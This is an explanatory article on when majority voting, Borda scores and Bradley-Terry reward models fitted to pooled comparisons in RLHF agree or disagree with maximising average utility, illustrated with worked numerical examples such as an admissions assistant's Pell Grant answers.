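# Aggregating pairwise preferences versus learning expected utility: when do they agree?

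## What is being compared?

A group can turn its members' preferences into a single choice by taking the options two at a time and counting how many people prefer each. It can also estimate how much each option is worth to each person and choose the one with the highest average. Voting theory mostly studies the first method, while utilitarian ethics and much of welfare economics rest on the second. The two methods often pick the same option, but they can pick different ones when an option helps a few people a great deal and makes everyone else slightly worse off.

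*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. A company builds an AI assistant to help high school students with college admissions and trains it on customers' judgments of which answers are more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. The majority get slightly better answers, but the low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

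The paper suggests that 80% of customers might be high-income but puts no figures on the gains and losses. For illustration, let an answer about the grant be worth 10 to each low-income student and −1 to each high-income student, with an answer on another subject counting as 0 for everyone. Average utility, the mean over all the people concerned, then rises by

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2

while the grant answer gets 20% of the votes. An option like this is a minority-benefit option: it has the higher average utility and loses a majority vote. The exact numbers matter little. With a 20/80 split, the grant answer keeps the higher average as long as each low-income student gains more than four times what each high-income student loses.

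### Utility and its units

Utility is a number representing how good an option is for a person. Ordinal information covers only the order of the options, such as a student preferring the grant answer to the other one. Cardinal information also covers the size of the gaps between them. Someone who rates three options 10, 9 and 0 has the same ordinal preferences as someone who rates them 10, 1 and 0, but the first mostly wants to avoid the worst option and the second mostly wants to get the best.

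Averaging utilities requires more than cardinal information about each person. The sum above also treats a low-income student's 10 and a high-income student's −1 as amounts on one scale, an assumption called interpersonal comparability. Suppose we recorded the high-income students' utilities in units a tenth the size. Their loss would be recorded as −10, and the average would be 2 − 8 = −6 instead of 1.2, even though no student's feelings about the grant or vote would have changed.

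According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a utilitarian sum requires everyone's utilities to share a unit but not a zero point, since adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every option's total by the same amount. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. How plausible this is depends partly on what utility stands for, because comparing private feelings across people is harder to justify than comparing resources. Accepting a common scale still leaves open the ethical question of whether average utility is the right goal.

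### Counting comparisons

Counting votes does not require a common scale. The win rate of one option against another is the share of comparisons between them that it wins, so the grant answer has a win rate of 20%. Under pairwise majority, an option beats another if its win rate is above one half, so the grant answer loses. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner.

His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favored scoring each option by its average win rate against the others, which is called its Borda score. In the classic version, voters rank the options and award points by position. This produces the same order as the average win rates when voters rank every option and every pair counts equally. Borda's method can differ from majority rule only when there are at least three options. The grant example has two, so each option's Borda score is just its win rate and the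 two methods agree.

Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, gives an example with three voters and four options. Two voters rank the options a, b, c, d, and the third ranks them b, c, d, a. Option a is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. But b has the higher Borda score, with 7 points to 6 for a. Option a's average win rate is 6/9, since it gets two thirds of the vote in every contest. Option b's is 7/9, since it gets one third of the vote against a and all of it against c and d.

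With these same three ballots, either a or b could have the higher average utility. If each voter rates the options 10, 9, 1 and 0 from best to worst, b averages 9.3 and a averages 6.7, which agrees with the Borda result. If each voter rates them 10, 2, 1 and 0 instead, a still averages 6.7 but b drops to 4.7, which agrees with the majority.

There may also be no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the standard case, in which a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third y above z above x, and the rest z above x above y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle. All three options have a Borda score of one half, so the Borda method returns a tie.

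### Noisy choices and the Bradley–Terry model

The examples so far assume that people always choose the option they prefer. Models of real comparison data usually allow for some randomness. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with utilities u chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 1, two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. At β = 0.1, a difference of 1 gives the better option only a 52% chance, and at β = 10 it gives more than 99.99%.

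Under the formula with β = 1, low-income students in the grant example choose the grant answer almost every time, and high-income students choose it 27% of the time despite preferring the other answer. The grant answer's overall win rate is then about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.27, or 41.5%. It still loses, but by less than in a straight vote.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score so that differences in score predict which answer people choose. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes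 reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Reward models are usually trained on pooled comparisons, which include the question and the answers but not who compared them. Public leaderboards of AI models also use pooled comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a dataset from one such leaderboard, LM Arena, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user, too few to learn much about any one person's utilities even if the votes had names attached.

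### Majority verdict, fitted utility, average utility

People can easily confuse three things they might compute or want to know about a group. The majority verdict records, for each pair of options, which one more people choose. The fitted utility is the set of scores, one per option, that best fits the pooled comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and a reward model is an attempt to estimate it. Average utility is the mean of the utility people get from an option. The three are as follows for the grant answer compared with an answer on another subject.

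| Quantity | What it depends on | Result for the grant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | Which option more people choose | Loses, 20% to 80% |
| Fitted utility, no noise in choices | Pooled win rate of 20% | Lower by 1.39 |
| Fitted utility, choices at β = 1 | Pooled win rate of 41.5% | Lower by 0.34 |
| Average utility | Each person's gain or loss on a common scale | Higher by 1.2 |

With two options, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. In the noiseless case that is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

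Fitted utility is the most likely of these to cause confusion because it looks like average utility. It is a number on a continuous scale, and it comes from a model in which utilities drive choices. If all customers shared the same utilities and chose according to the model, enough comparisons would recover those utilities up to an added constant. When customers differ, the fit still returns one set of scores, as if a single person had made all the choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user." In the grant example at β = 1, the mythical user loses 0.34 from reading about the grant, while each actual customer either gains 10 or loses 1.

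*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) reverses the example. 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose some larger amount M. At M = 3, the average utility is −0.2, but the fitted utility is about 0.10. At M = 100, the average falls to −29.3, but the fitted utility is still positive, at about 0.05. The minority already choose against the option about 95% of the time at M = 3, so a larger loss can change their choices very little.

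*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fitted utility as the product of an aggregation rule rather than a neutral "human preference." In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove that the fitted scores rank options by Borda score when comparisons are unlimited and each option's score can be chosen freely. The fitted utility can therefore differ from the majority preference as well as from average utility. For example, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to Singh's three voters, with every pair compared equally often, would score b above a, although two of the three prefer a.

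### An average over people

Papers on learning from comparisons often call average utility "expected utility." In decision theory, that phrase usually refers to risk. The expected utility of a lottery ticket, for example, is the average utility of the possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Here the probabilities describe which customer we draw, not a gamble that any customer faces. A customer drawn at random has a 20% chance of being someone who gains 10 from the grant answer and an 80% chance of being someone who loses 1, so the expected utility is 1.2. Aiyer and Shao take the expectation over users in this sense, and also over the tasks each user brings.

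Siththaranjan and colleagues define the average more broadly, over what they call "hidden context," which is anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the data the model learns from. This includes the identity of the person choosing and the instruction they were following, and it can include passing lapses of judgment. Instructions differ in a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released, where some comparisons reflect which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. If a model is fitted to both with no record of which is which, its scores must reflect how much helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm. Here the average is over objectives, so it needs a common scale between objectives rather than between people.

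### What agreement can mean

Two methods may agree by picking the same winner. That is enough when the group will choose once from a fixed list, and it is close to what Gölz and colleagues care about, since they judge a method by the average utility of what it selects. But if the winner might become unavailable, agreeing on it is not enough, because methods that both put *a* first can still disagree about whether *b* or *c* should replace it.

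A stricter standard requires the same ranking of all the options. Aiyer and Shao count a method as wrong if it puts even one pair out of order. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise call a fitted utility equivalent to average utility when both order every pair the same way. Aouad and colleagues also aim to meet this standard.

Under the strictest standard, the two methods agree only if they produce the same gaps between scores. The scores themselves needn't match, since Lambert points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. The gaps matter once a developer trains a model on the scores. In an idealized version of that training, for which Halpern and colleagues give the formula, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e raised to the product of its score and a multiplier. The multiplier sets how strongly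 the training favors higher-scoring answers.

Suppose three answers start out equally likely and have average utilities of 0, 1 and 3. With the multiplier at 1, training on these utilities gives the best answer a probability of 84%. If the fitted scores are instead 0, 2 and 2.1, the ranking is the same, but training gives the best answer only 49% and the second-best 45%. The average utility of the model's answers is 1.93, compared with 2.65 when training uses the true utilities.

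## When does majority rule pick the option with the highest average utility?

Suppose a change helps some people and hurts the rest, and everyone votes for whichever option is better for them. Let p be the share of people it helps, G their average gain, and L the average loss among the others. The change raises average utility if

pG > (1 − p)L

and wins a majority vote if p > 1/2. Solving the first inequality for p makes the two conditions easier to compare. The change raises average utility when p is greater than L/(G + L), a threshold that equals one half only when G and L are equal. If they differ, the vote and the average disagree whenever p lies between that threshold and one half.

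In the grant example, G is 10 and L is 1, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The two methods disagree when low-income students make up between 9% and 50% of customers. If low-income students made up 5%, the average would be 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45, and both methods would reject the grant answer.

The same inequality shows how much more each member of a minority must gain than each member of the majority loses for the minority's option to have the higher average utility. Members of a 10% minority must gain more than nine times as much, and members of a 20% minority more than four times as much. For a 49% minority, 5% more is enough. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) starts from a similar split, in which 51% of voters slightly prefer one candidate and 49% strongly prefer the other.

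### Median and mean

The economist Marcus Pivato states the condition in a form that also covers groups whose members all have different amounts at stake. It uses each person's utility for the first option minus their utility for the second. A strict majority prefers the first option when the median difference is positive, and the first option has the higher average utility when the mean difference is positive. The two methods therefore agree when the median and the mean have the same sign. In the grant example the median is −1 and the mean is 1.2, so the two methods disagree.

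Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, calls a population "reasonable" with respect to two options when the majority prefers the one with the higher average utility. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) uses Pivato's later term, "concordant," and notes that agreement depends on the joint distribution of people's utilities for the two options. Ballots alone cannot establish agreement because they show only which option each person prefers, not by how much.

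Pivato also shows that the signs must match if the absolute mean difference is larger than the standard deviation of the differences. To see why, suppose the mean is a positive number m, but at least half the people have a difference of zero or less. Each of their differences is at least m below the mean, so the other people's differences must average at least m above it. The standard deviation is therefore at least m. So when a majority picks the option with lower average utility, the loss in average utility is at most one standard deviation of the differences.

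The grant example has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so it fails the condition, as it must. But a population can fail the condition and still be reasonable. If low-income students made up 55% of customers, the mean would be 5.05 and the standard deviation 5.47, but the grant answer would win the majority vote and have the higher average utility. At 60%, the mean would be 5.6 and the standard deviation 5.39, so the condition would hold.

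### Equal stakes

The simplest case of agreement is when everyone has the same amount at stake. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, studied a committee that must decide how many yes votes a proposal needs to pass, before its members know what proposals will come up. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, and ignored differences in how strongly they feel. A member then loses as much when the committee rejects a proposal they like as when it adopts one they dislike, so the best rule is the one that puts a typical member on the losing side least often. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that this rule is simple majority.

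In a committee of five, each member gets their way in 69% of votes when a proposal needs three yes votes to pass. The figure falls to 63% when it needs four and to 53% when it needs all five.

The result holds under weaker assumptions than Rae's. If everyone has one unit at stake, total utility is the number of people who get their way minus the number who don't. Siding with the larger group maximizes this total in every vote, so it also does best on average, even if people's votes are correlated. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2017) generalizes this argument to rules that can give some people's votes more weight than others'.

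Rae also considered "positional preferences," such as when a conservative member minds an unwanted change more than a missed opportunity. If everyone who gains from a change gains G and everyone who loses from it loses L, the best rule is to adopt the change when its share of the vote exceeds L/(G + L), the threshold derived above. When losses are twice as large as gains, the threshold is two-thirds. For answers about the Pell Grant, it would be one-eleventh, so the grant answer would pass with 20% of the vote. But to set such a threshold, the company would already have to know how much each side stands to gain or lose.

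### Unknown stakes

In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) study a group that must settle on a rule for choosing between two options, A and B, before each person learns which option they prefer and how strongly. In their model, people are alike in advance, and neither option is more likely to be popular. Schmitz and Tröger look for the rule with the highest expected utility among those that treat everyone alike and make honesty each person's best strategy whatever the others do. They prove that any rule meeting these two conditions can depend only on the number of people supporting each option, and that an extra supporter can never lower an option's chances.

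Majority rule is the best of these rules if people's utilities are "affiliated," which roughly means that the more one person likes an option, the more likely others are to like it too. Schmitz and Tröger give the example of defense spending, which everyone may value more when there is a military threat. Independent utilities also count as affiliated.

The proof has two steps. First, affiliation implies that option B's expected utility to a typical person does not fall as more people support it. Second, because the model treats the options alike, B's expected utility with k supporters out of n is the negative of its expected utility with n − k supporters. B's expected utility is therefore positive when more than half the people support it and negative when fewer than half do, so the group should follow the majority.

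The first step fails when people in small minorities tend to have more at stake. Schmitz and Tröger construct an example with three people. Half the time, most people lose 1 from option B, but occasionally someone gains 3. The other half of the time, most people gain 1 from B, but occasionally someone loses 3. When the vote splits two to one, the lone voter probably has 3 at stake and the other two only 1 each, so the majority usually picks the option with lower average utility. Tossing a coin unless all three agree is the best rule here among those under which honesty is best whatever the others do. Choosing the option with fewer votes whenever the vote is split would give people higher expected utility, and Schmitz and Tröger show that nobody would expect to gain by lying as long as the others were honest. But this rule is more fragile, because someone who learned that the other two were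 split could get their way by voting against their own preference.

The grant example is similar. A student who gains a lot from reading about the grant is probably in the minority, whereas under affiliation a strong liking for an answer would suggest that others like it too.

Even when majority rule is the best rule available, it can pick the wrong option in a particular vote. Suppose three people are each equally likely to prefer either option and equally likely to have 1 or 3 units of utility at stake, all independently. When one person with 3 units at stake opposes two people with 1 each, the majority's option wins even though the other has higher total utility. This happens with probability 3/32, or about 9%, but no rule based on vote counts does better on average.

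Asking people how strongly they feel would not help in this example either. If utilities are independent and nobody pays for influence, everyone who prefers B will report whatever strength gives B the best chance. Schmitz and Tröger show that majority rule is then the best rule that treats people alike and gives them no incentive to lie. This result is specific to two options. For three or more options, Kim (2013), in *Ordinal Versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, designs a rule that uses the strength of preferences, gives people no incentive to lie, and produces higher average utility than any rule based on rankings alone.

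### Weighting votes by stakes

If a group knows in advance who is likely to have more at stake, it can give those people more votes. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, show that when people's utilities are independent and there are no payments, the best rule for choosing between two options is weighted majority voting. Each person's weight is their expected gain from getting the option they prefer.

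Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, derives the weights for a weighted vote that picks the option with the higher expected total utility. Suppose person i gains aᵢ in expectation from option A if they prefer A, and bᵢ from option B if they prefer B. Given the votes, A has the higher expected total if the sum of its supporters' aᵢ exceeds the sum of its opponents' bᵢ. Adding the supporters' bᵢ to both sides gives a weighted vote in which each person has weight aᵢ + bᵢ and A wins if its supporters' total weight exceeds the sum of everyone's bᵢ. If each person has equal stakes in the two options (aᵢ = bᵢ), the side with more at stake in total wins.

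In the grant example, a low-income student would get ten votes and a high-income student one. Out of every five students, the one with a low income would cast ten votes for the grant answer and the other four would each cast one against it, so it would win with 71% of the vote. Azrieli's example is an academic department deciding whether to hire someone, where colleagues in the candidate's field have much more to gain or lose than the rest. If everyone is equally likely to support either option, and each person's stakes are the same whichever they prefer, then giving everyone one vote loses no average utility when stakes are equal across people, and the loss grows as stakes become more unequal.

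These weights use expected stakes, so the result can still be wrong when people care more or less than expected. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey prove that majority votes rank the options by total utility when each person's vote is weighted by their actual stake in the decision. The votes for an option then add up to what its supporters gain from it, and the votes against add up to what its opponents lose, so the option with the higher total wins. If gains to worse-off people count for more, the theorem still applies, and the votes rank the options by the adjusted total.

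Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed to find the best option when the stakes are known, because stakes show how much the choice matters to each person but not which option they prefer. A town may know that the people living beside a proposed road have the most at stake without knowing whether they want it. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires a separate set of weights for every pair of options, because someone can care a lot about the choice between A and B and very little about the choice between B and C.

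Voting can also become weighted without anyone assigning weights, if it takes effort and is optional. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a person votes only if the effort matters less to them than their stake in the result times the chance that their vote decides it. People with more at stake therefore vote more often. In the simplest version, where every level of effort up to some maximum is equally likely, turnout is proportional to stakes. Low-income students would vote about ten times as often as high-income students, and the grant answer would again get about 71% of the votes.

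That figure leaves out a second effect. A vote for the side that is behind is more likely to be decisive, so more of that side's supporters vote. This can narrow the lead but cannot reverse it, since the extra turnout lasts only as long as the side is behind. Krishna and Morgan (2015), the published version of the paper, gives conditions under which a large election is certain to pick the option with the higher average utility, and shows that it can fail otherwise. The 2012 model assumes that how hard it is to vote does not depend on which side a person is on. If low-income students had less time to vote, for example, their turnout would understate how much they had at stake.

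### Cycles among three or more options

When there are more than two options, Pivato calls a population reasonable if, for every pair, the median and mean utility differences across voters have the same sign. Majority vote then ranks each pair the same way average utility does, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the option with the highest average utility is the Condorcet winner. Any voting rule that always elects a Condorcet winner will choose it.

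The methods always agree when each person finds each option either acceptable or not, with a utility of 1 or 0. In a contest between two options, people who accept both or neither have no preference, and everyone else votes for the one they accept, so the option that more people accept wins. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) gives the resulting lemma, which it describes as folklore: an option has the highest total utility exactly when no other option beats it.

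If the population is not reasonable, there may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose the first of three voters rates options x, y and z 10, 9 and 0, the second rates them 0, 10 and 1, and the third rates them 5, 0 and 10. Their rankings form the cycle described earlier.

| Contest | Votes | Total utility at stake on each side |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | x wins, 2 to 1 | y wins, 10 to 6 |
| y against z | y wins, 2 to 1 | y wins, 18 to 10 |
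| z against x | z wins, 2 to 1 | x wins, 10 to 6 |

The average utilities are 5 for x, 6.3 for y and 3.7 for z. In the first and last contests, two voters with little at stake outvote one with more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that every such cycle must include at least one contest like this. This is because the mean advantages of x over y, y over z and z over x always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The median advantages can all be positive, and in this example they are 1, 9 and 1. If the voters had votes in proportion to their stakes, y would beat both x and z, and the cycle would disappear.

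Majority rule can also fail to pick the option with the highest average utility when a group votes on several issues separately. Suppose each of three proposals raises a different person's utility by 3 and lowers the utility of the other two by 1 each. All three proposals fail by two votes to one. If all three passed, each person would gain 3 and lose 2, so everyone would prefer the full package to nothing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey include this kind of result, known as the paradox of referenda, among the problems that weighted votes avoid.

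### Large populations

Pivato argues that reasonable populations are more common than they might seem. Suppose each person's utilities come independently from the same probability distribution with finite variance. If the difference between any two options' utilities has a median and mean of the same sign, the probability that the population is reasonable approaches 1 as the population grows. Jointly normal utilities meet this condition as long as no two options have the same mean utility, because the difference between two such utilities is also normal, so its median equals its mean. Pivato also mentions companion results for scoring rules such as Borda's.

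Pivato also estimates how large the population must be. For m options and n voters, with n large enough, the probability that the population is not reasonable is less than

(m²/2) × (2√n × qⁿ + C/n).

The first term in the second bracket covers the risk that the median of the actual population has the wrong sign, and the second term covers the same risk for the mean. The constant q depends on how divided people are. Let r be the probability that a person prefers the option with the lower average utility, for the pair of options where this probability is highest. Then q = 2√(r(1 − r)), which is about 0.98 when r is 40%. The constant C is the variance of the utility differences divided by the square of their mean, for the pair where this ratio is largest. The ratio is about 13 in the grant example.

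Pivato illustrates the formula with 7 options, 10,000 voters, q = 0.98 and C = 10. The term containing q is then negligible, and the bound is about 24.5 × 10/10,000, or 2.5%. The Condorcet winner therefore has the highest average utility with probability at least 97.5%. With ten times as many voters, the bound falls to 0.25%.

These constants are illustrative, not drawn from data on real voters. The result is also sensitive to q when opinion is close to evenly split. If r is 49% instead of 40%, q rises to about 0.9998 and the bound for 10,000 voters is far above 1, so it gives no guarantee. With 100,000 voters, the bound is again about 0.25%. A close race between the top two options is less of a concern, because if their average utilities are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one lowers average utility only slightly.

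### Voters with ideal points

Pivato finds similar agreement in spatial models, which represent policies as points in a space whose dimensions might be the tax rate and the level of public spending. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Suppose the ideal points follow a normal distribution and each voter's loss is the squared distance between their ideal point and the chosen policy. In a large population, the policy closest to the average ideal point is then very likely to be both the Condorcet winner and the policy with the highest average utility.

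A policy's average squared distance from the voters equals a constant plus its squared distance from the average ideal point, so policies nearer that point have higher average utility. In a vote between two policies, a straight boundary halfway between them separates the voters closer to one from those closer to the other. With a normal distribution, any straight boundary through the average ideal point has half the voters on each side. If one policy is nearer the average ideal point, the boundary between the policies misses that point, and the nearer policy gets more than half the votes. Pivato extends the result to any distribution that looks the same in every direction from its center, if losses grow faster and faster with distance.

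Majority rule may not pick the option with the highest average utility if the voters' ideal points are lopsided. Suppose three voters choosing a budget have ideal points of 0, 0 and 9. Two of them prefer a budget of 0 to a budget of 3, so 0 wins. If each voter's loss is the squared distance from their ideal point, 0 is the worse option, with a total loss of 81 compared with 9 + 9 + 36 = 54 for a budget of 3. If the loss is the distance itself, the same ballots pick the better option, because the total loss is 9 at a budget of 0 and 12 at a budget of 3.

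### Skewed and correlated preferences

A larger population makes the vote and the average more likely to agree only if the underlying distribution's median and mean have the same sign. As more people join, the population's median and mean tend to get closer to those of the distribution. If those have opposite signs, a larger population makes disagreement more likely. Suppose we draw customers at random for the grant example, with a 20% chance that each is a low-income student. In a group of 5, the vote and the average agree 39% of the time, usually because the group includes no low-income students. In a group of 101, they agree only about 0.2% of the time.

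Even when the distribution is skewed, the two methods disagree only if zero falls between the median and the mean. This can happen when a few people gain a lot and many lose a little, or the reverse. If high-income students also gained slightly from the grant answer, the distribution could be just as skewed, but the methods would agree.

Pivato's calculations also assume that people's utilities are independent, but Pivato cites evidence that real voters' preferences tend to resemble those of others in their community. The large-population results still hold if the population's median and mean are close to those of the underlying distribution, as they are when correlations are weak. But if most people's preferences move together with those of a few large groups, adding more members of the same groups does little to average out chance differences between the groups.

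Whether a real population is reasonable is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary between decisions. Pivato suggests surveying a representative sample to estimate people's utilities, for example from what they would be willing to pay, and relying on a majority vote only if the sample looks reasonable. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. Low-income students might each offer $5 for information about the grant, and high-income students $2 each to read about something else. The average would then be 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, and the survey would wrongly indicate that the majority vote was safe to follow.

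## What does a utility function fitted to pooled comparisons measure?

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda score, not by majority vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two methods pick different winners. Two people rank three colors in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But red has 7 Borda points to blue's 6 and green's 2, so the model ranks red first.

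If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives red a score of 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24. These scores predict the following win rates.

| Contest | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 18 points, and one has the wrong winner. But the average win rates are exactly right. In both the data and the fit, red wins 70% of its comparisons on average, blue wins 60%, and green wins 20%.

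### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Let P(x, y) be the win rate of x against y. With unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the scores r that minimize

L(r) = −Σ P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different options. The loss is high when the scores make common choices look unlikely.

To find the minimum, take the derivative with respect to one option's score, r(x). That score appears in the terms for x's wins and in the terms for its losses. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and P(y, x) = 1 − P(x, y), so the two terms for each opponent y combine into a simple difference:

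∂L/∂r(x) = Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y)], summed over the opponents y.

This is zero at the minimum, so the win rates that the model predicts for x have the same sum as its observed win rates, and therefore the same average across opponents.

We still need to show that a higher average win rate means a higher score. Let f(t) be the average predicted win rate of an option with score t against the whole list, counting its comparison with itself as half a win. Every option is compared with the same list, so f is the same for all of them, and it rises with t. Since f(r(x)) matches x's observed average win rate, one option has a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

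The proof assumes unlimited data, a separate and unrestricted score for each option, and the same mix of opponents for every option. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum. There is no minimum if one option wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the fit. A common remedy is to add a small penalty for large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, with this penalty, an option's observed average win rate equals its predicted average plus a constant times its score. Both terms of that sum rise with the score, so the ranking is still by Borda score.

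The proof does not assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model or that they share the same preferences. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of averages to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. These earlier versions all assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model, which makes sense if each player has a single true strength. In 2009, Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's method in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it in 2023 for RLHF, where the comparisons come from people who may want different things.

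### Percentile ranks instead of utilities

The Borda score is an average over opponents, but it can also be written as an average over people. Suppose people always choose the option they prefer. An option x's percentile rank for one person is the share of the other options that person likes less than x, counting ties as half. The average of this rank over people equals x's Borda score, because both add up the same wins, only in a different order.

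Siththaranjan and colleagues use this identity to compare the Borda score with average utility:

Borda score of x = average over people of Fᵢ(uᵢ(x))

Average utility of x = average over people of uᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for x, and Fᵢ converts it into a percentile rank. Their version also counts an option's comparison with itself as half a win, which changes the numbers but not the order.

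Converting utilities into percentile ranks puts everyone on the same 0-to-1 scale, so someone with a lot at stake counts no more than someone with very little. In the grant example, a low-income student's gain of 10 and a high-income student's loss of 1 each count as one place in a ranking of two options.

The conversion can also compress the extremes of each person's list. Suppose someone's utilities for a large set of answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer whose utility rises from 0 to 1 moves from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but one whose utility rises from 2 to 3 moves only from the 98th to just below the 100th.

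The fitted scores can therefore rank answers differently from average utility, even when every majority vote matches the average-utility ranking. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three groups of people value three answers as follows.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
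| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

A beats both other answers with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%, so majority rule ranks the answers in the same order as average utility. But B has the highest Borda score, because everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of people rank A last. If A were worth 1,000 to its supporters instead of 10, its average utility would rise to 600, but its Borda score would still be 0.60.

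Halpern and colleagues write that Borda's method favors broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. They also report the classic criticism that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

If choices are noisy, each person's contribution to an option's Borda score is a smoothed version of the option's percentile rank in that person's preferences. It still lies between 0 and 1, however large the person's utility for the option.

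### Fitting scores to ratings

Suppose people rated each option instead of comparing pairs, and person i's rating of option x was their utility uᵢ(x) on a common scale. Least-squares regression would then give each option the score s that minimizes the average of (s − uᵢ(x))² over people. The derivative of that average with respect to s is 2(s − average utility of x), so the minimizing score is the average utility.

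Regression would therefore give the three answers scores of 6, 2.8 and 2, and put the grant answer 1.2 above the alternative. Each score depends only on the ratings of that option, so adding or removing other options doesn't change it. Real ratings may or may not come close to utilities on a common scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer regression in cases like the grant example. They also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

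### Which options are compared, and how often

An option's Borda score depends on which opponents it faces. If a developer picks the two options in each comparison independently but picks some more often than others, the proof still holds, but the average weights each opponent by how often it appears.

This can change the winner. In the three-answer example, A does better than B by 0.1 when the opponent is A or B, again counting a comparison with itself as half a win. When the opponent is C, B does better by 0.3, because it beats C 90% of the time and A does so only 60% of the time. If C makes up a share q of the answers drawn, B's lead over A is

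0.3q − 0.1(1 − q),

which is positive when q is greater than one quarter. With equal sampling, q is one third and B comes first. If the developer drew C only a fifth of the time, A would come first, although everyone's preferences would be the same.

In RLHF, language models usually generate the answers that people compare, so the weights depend on what those models tend to write. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes the same effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. If the model generated the answers before this training, DPO favors those that win most often against its typical answers. The chapter notes that developers may collect too many comparisons of long or controversial answers, which changes the voting rule that the training follows. It also says DPO raises each answer's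 probability in proportion to its Borda score, but the proof by Halpern and colleagues supports only the weaker claim that answers with higher Borda scores get larger proportional increases.

If some options face different opponents from others, the predicted average win rates still match the observed ones, but the scores may not follow them. A chess player who beats beginners 90% of the time can deserve a lower rating than one who wins half their games against grandmasters. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for opponents' strength in this way. But when people disagree about which options are strong, the adjustment depends on which pairs they compared.

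### Near-duplicates

Adding a near-duplicate of an option changes the mix of opponents each option is compared with, which can reverse the fitted ranking. In the color example, green comes directly below red on all five ballots, so it could be a slightly worse shade of red. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two, and the fit puts blue ahead by 0.41. With green included, the votes between red and blue stay the same, but the fit puts red ahead by 0.31 because all five people prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green.

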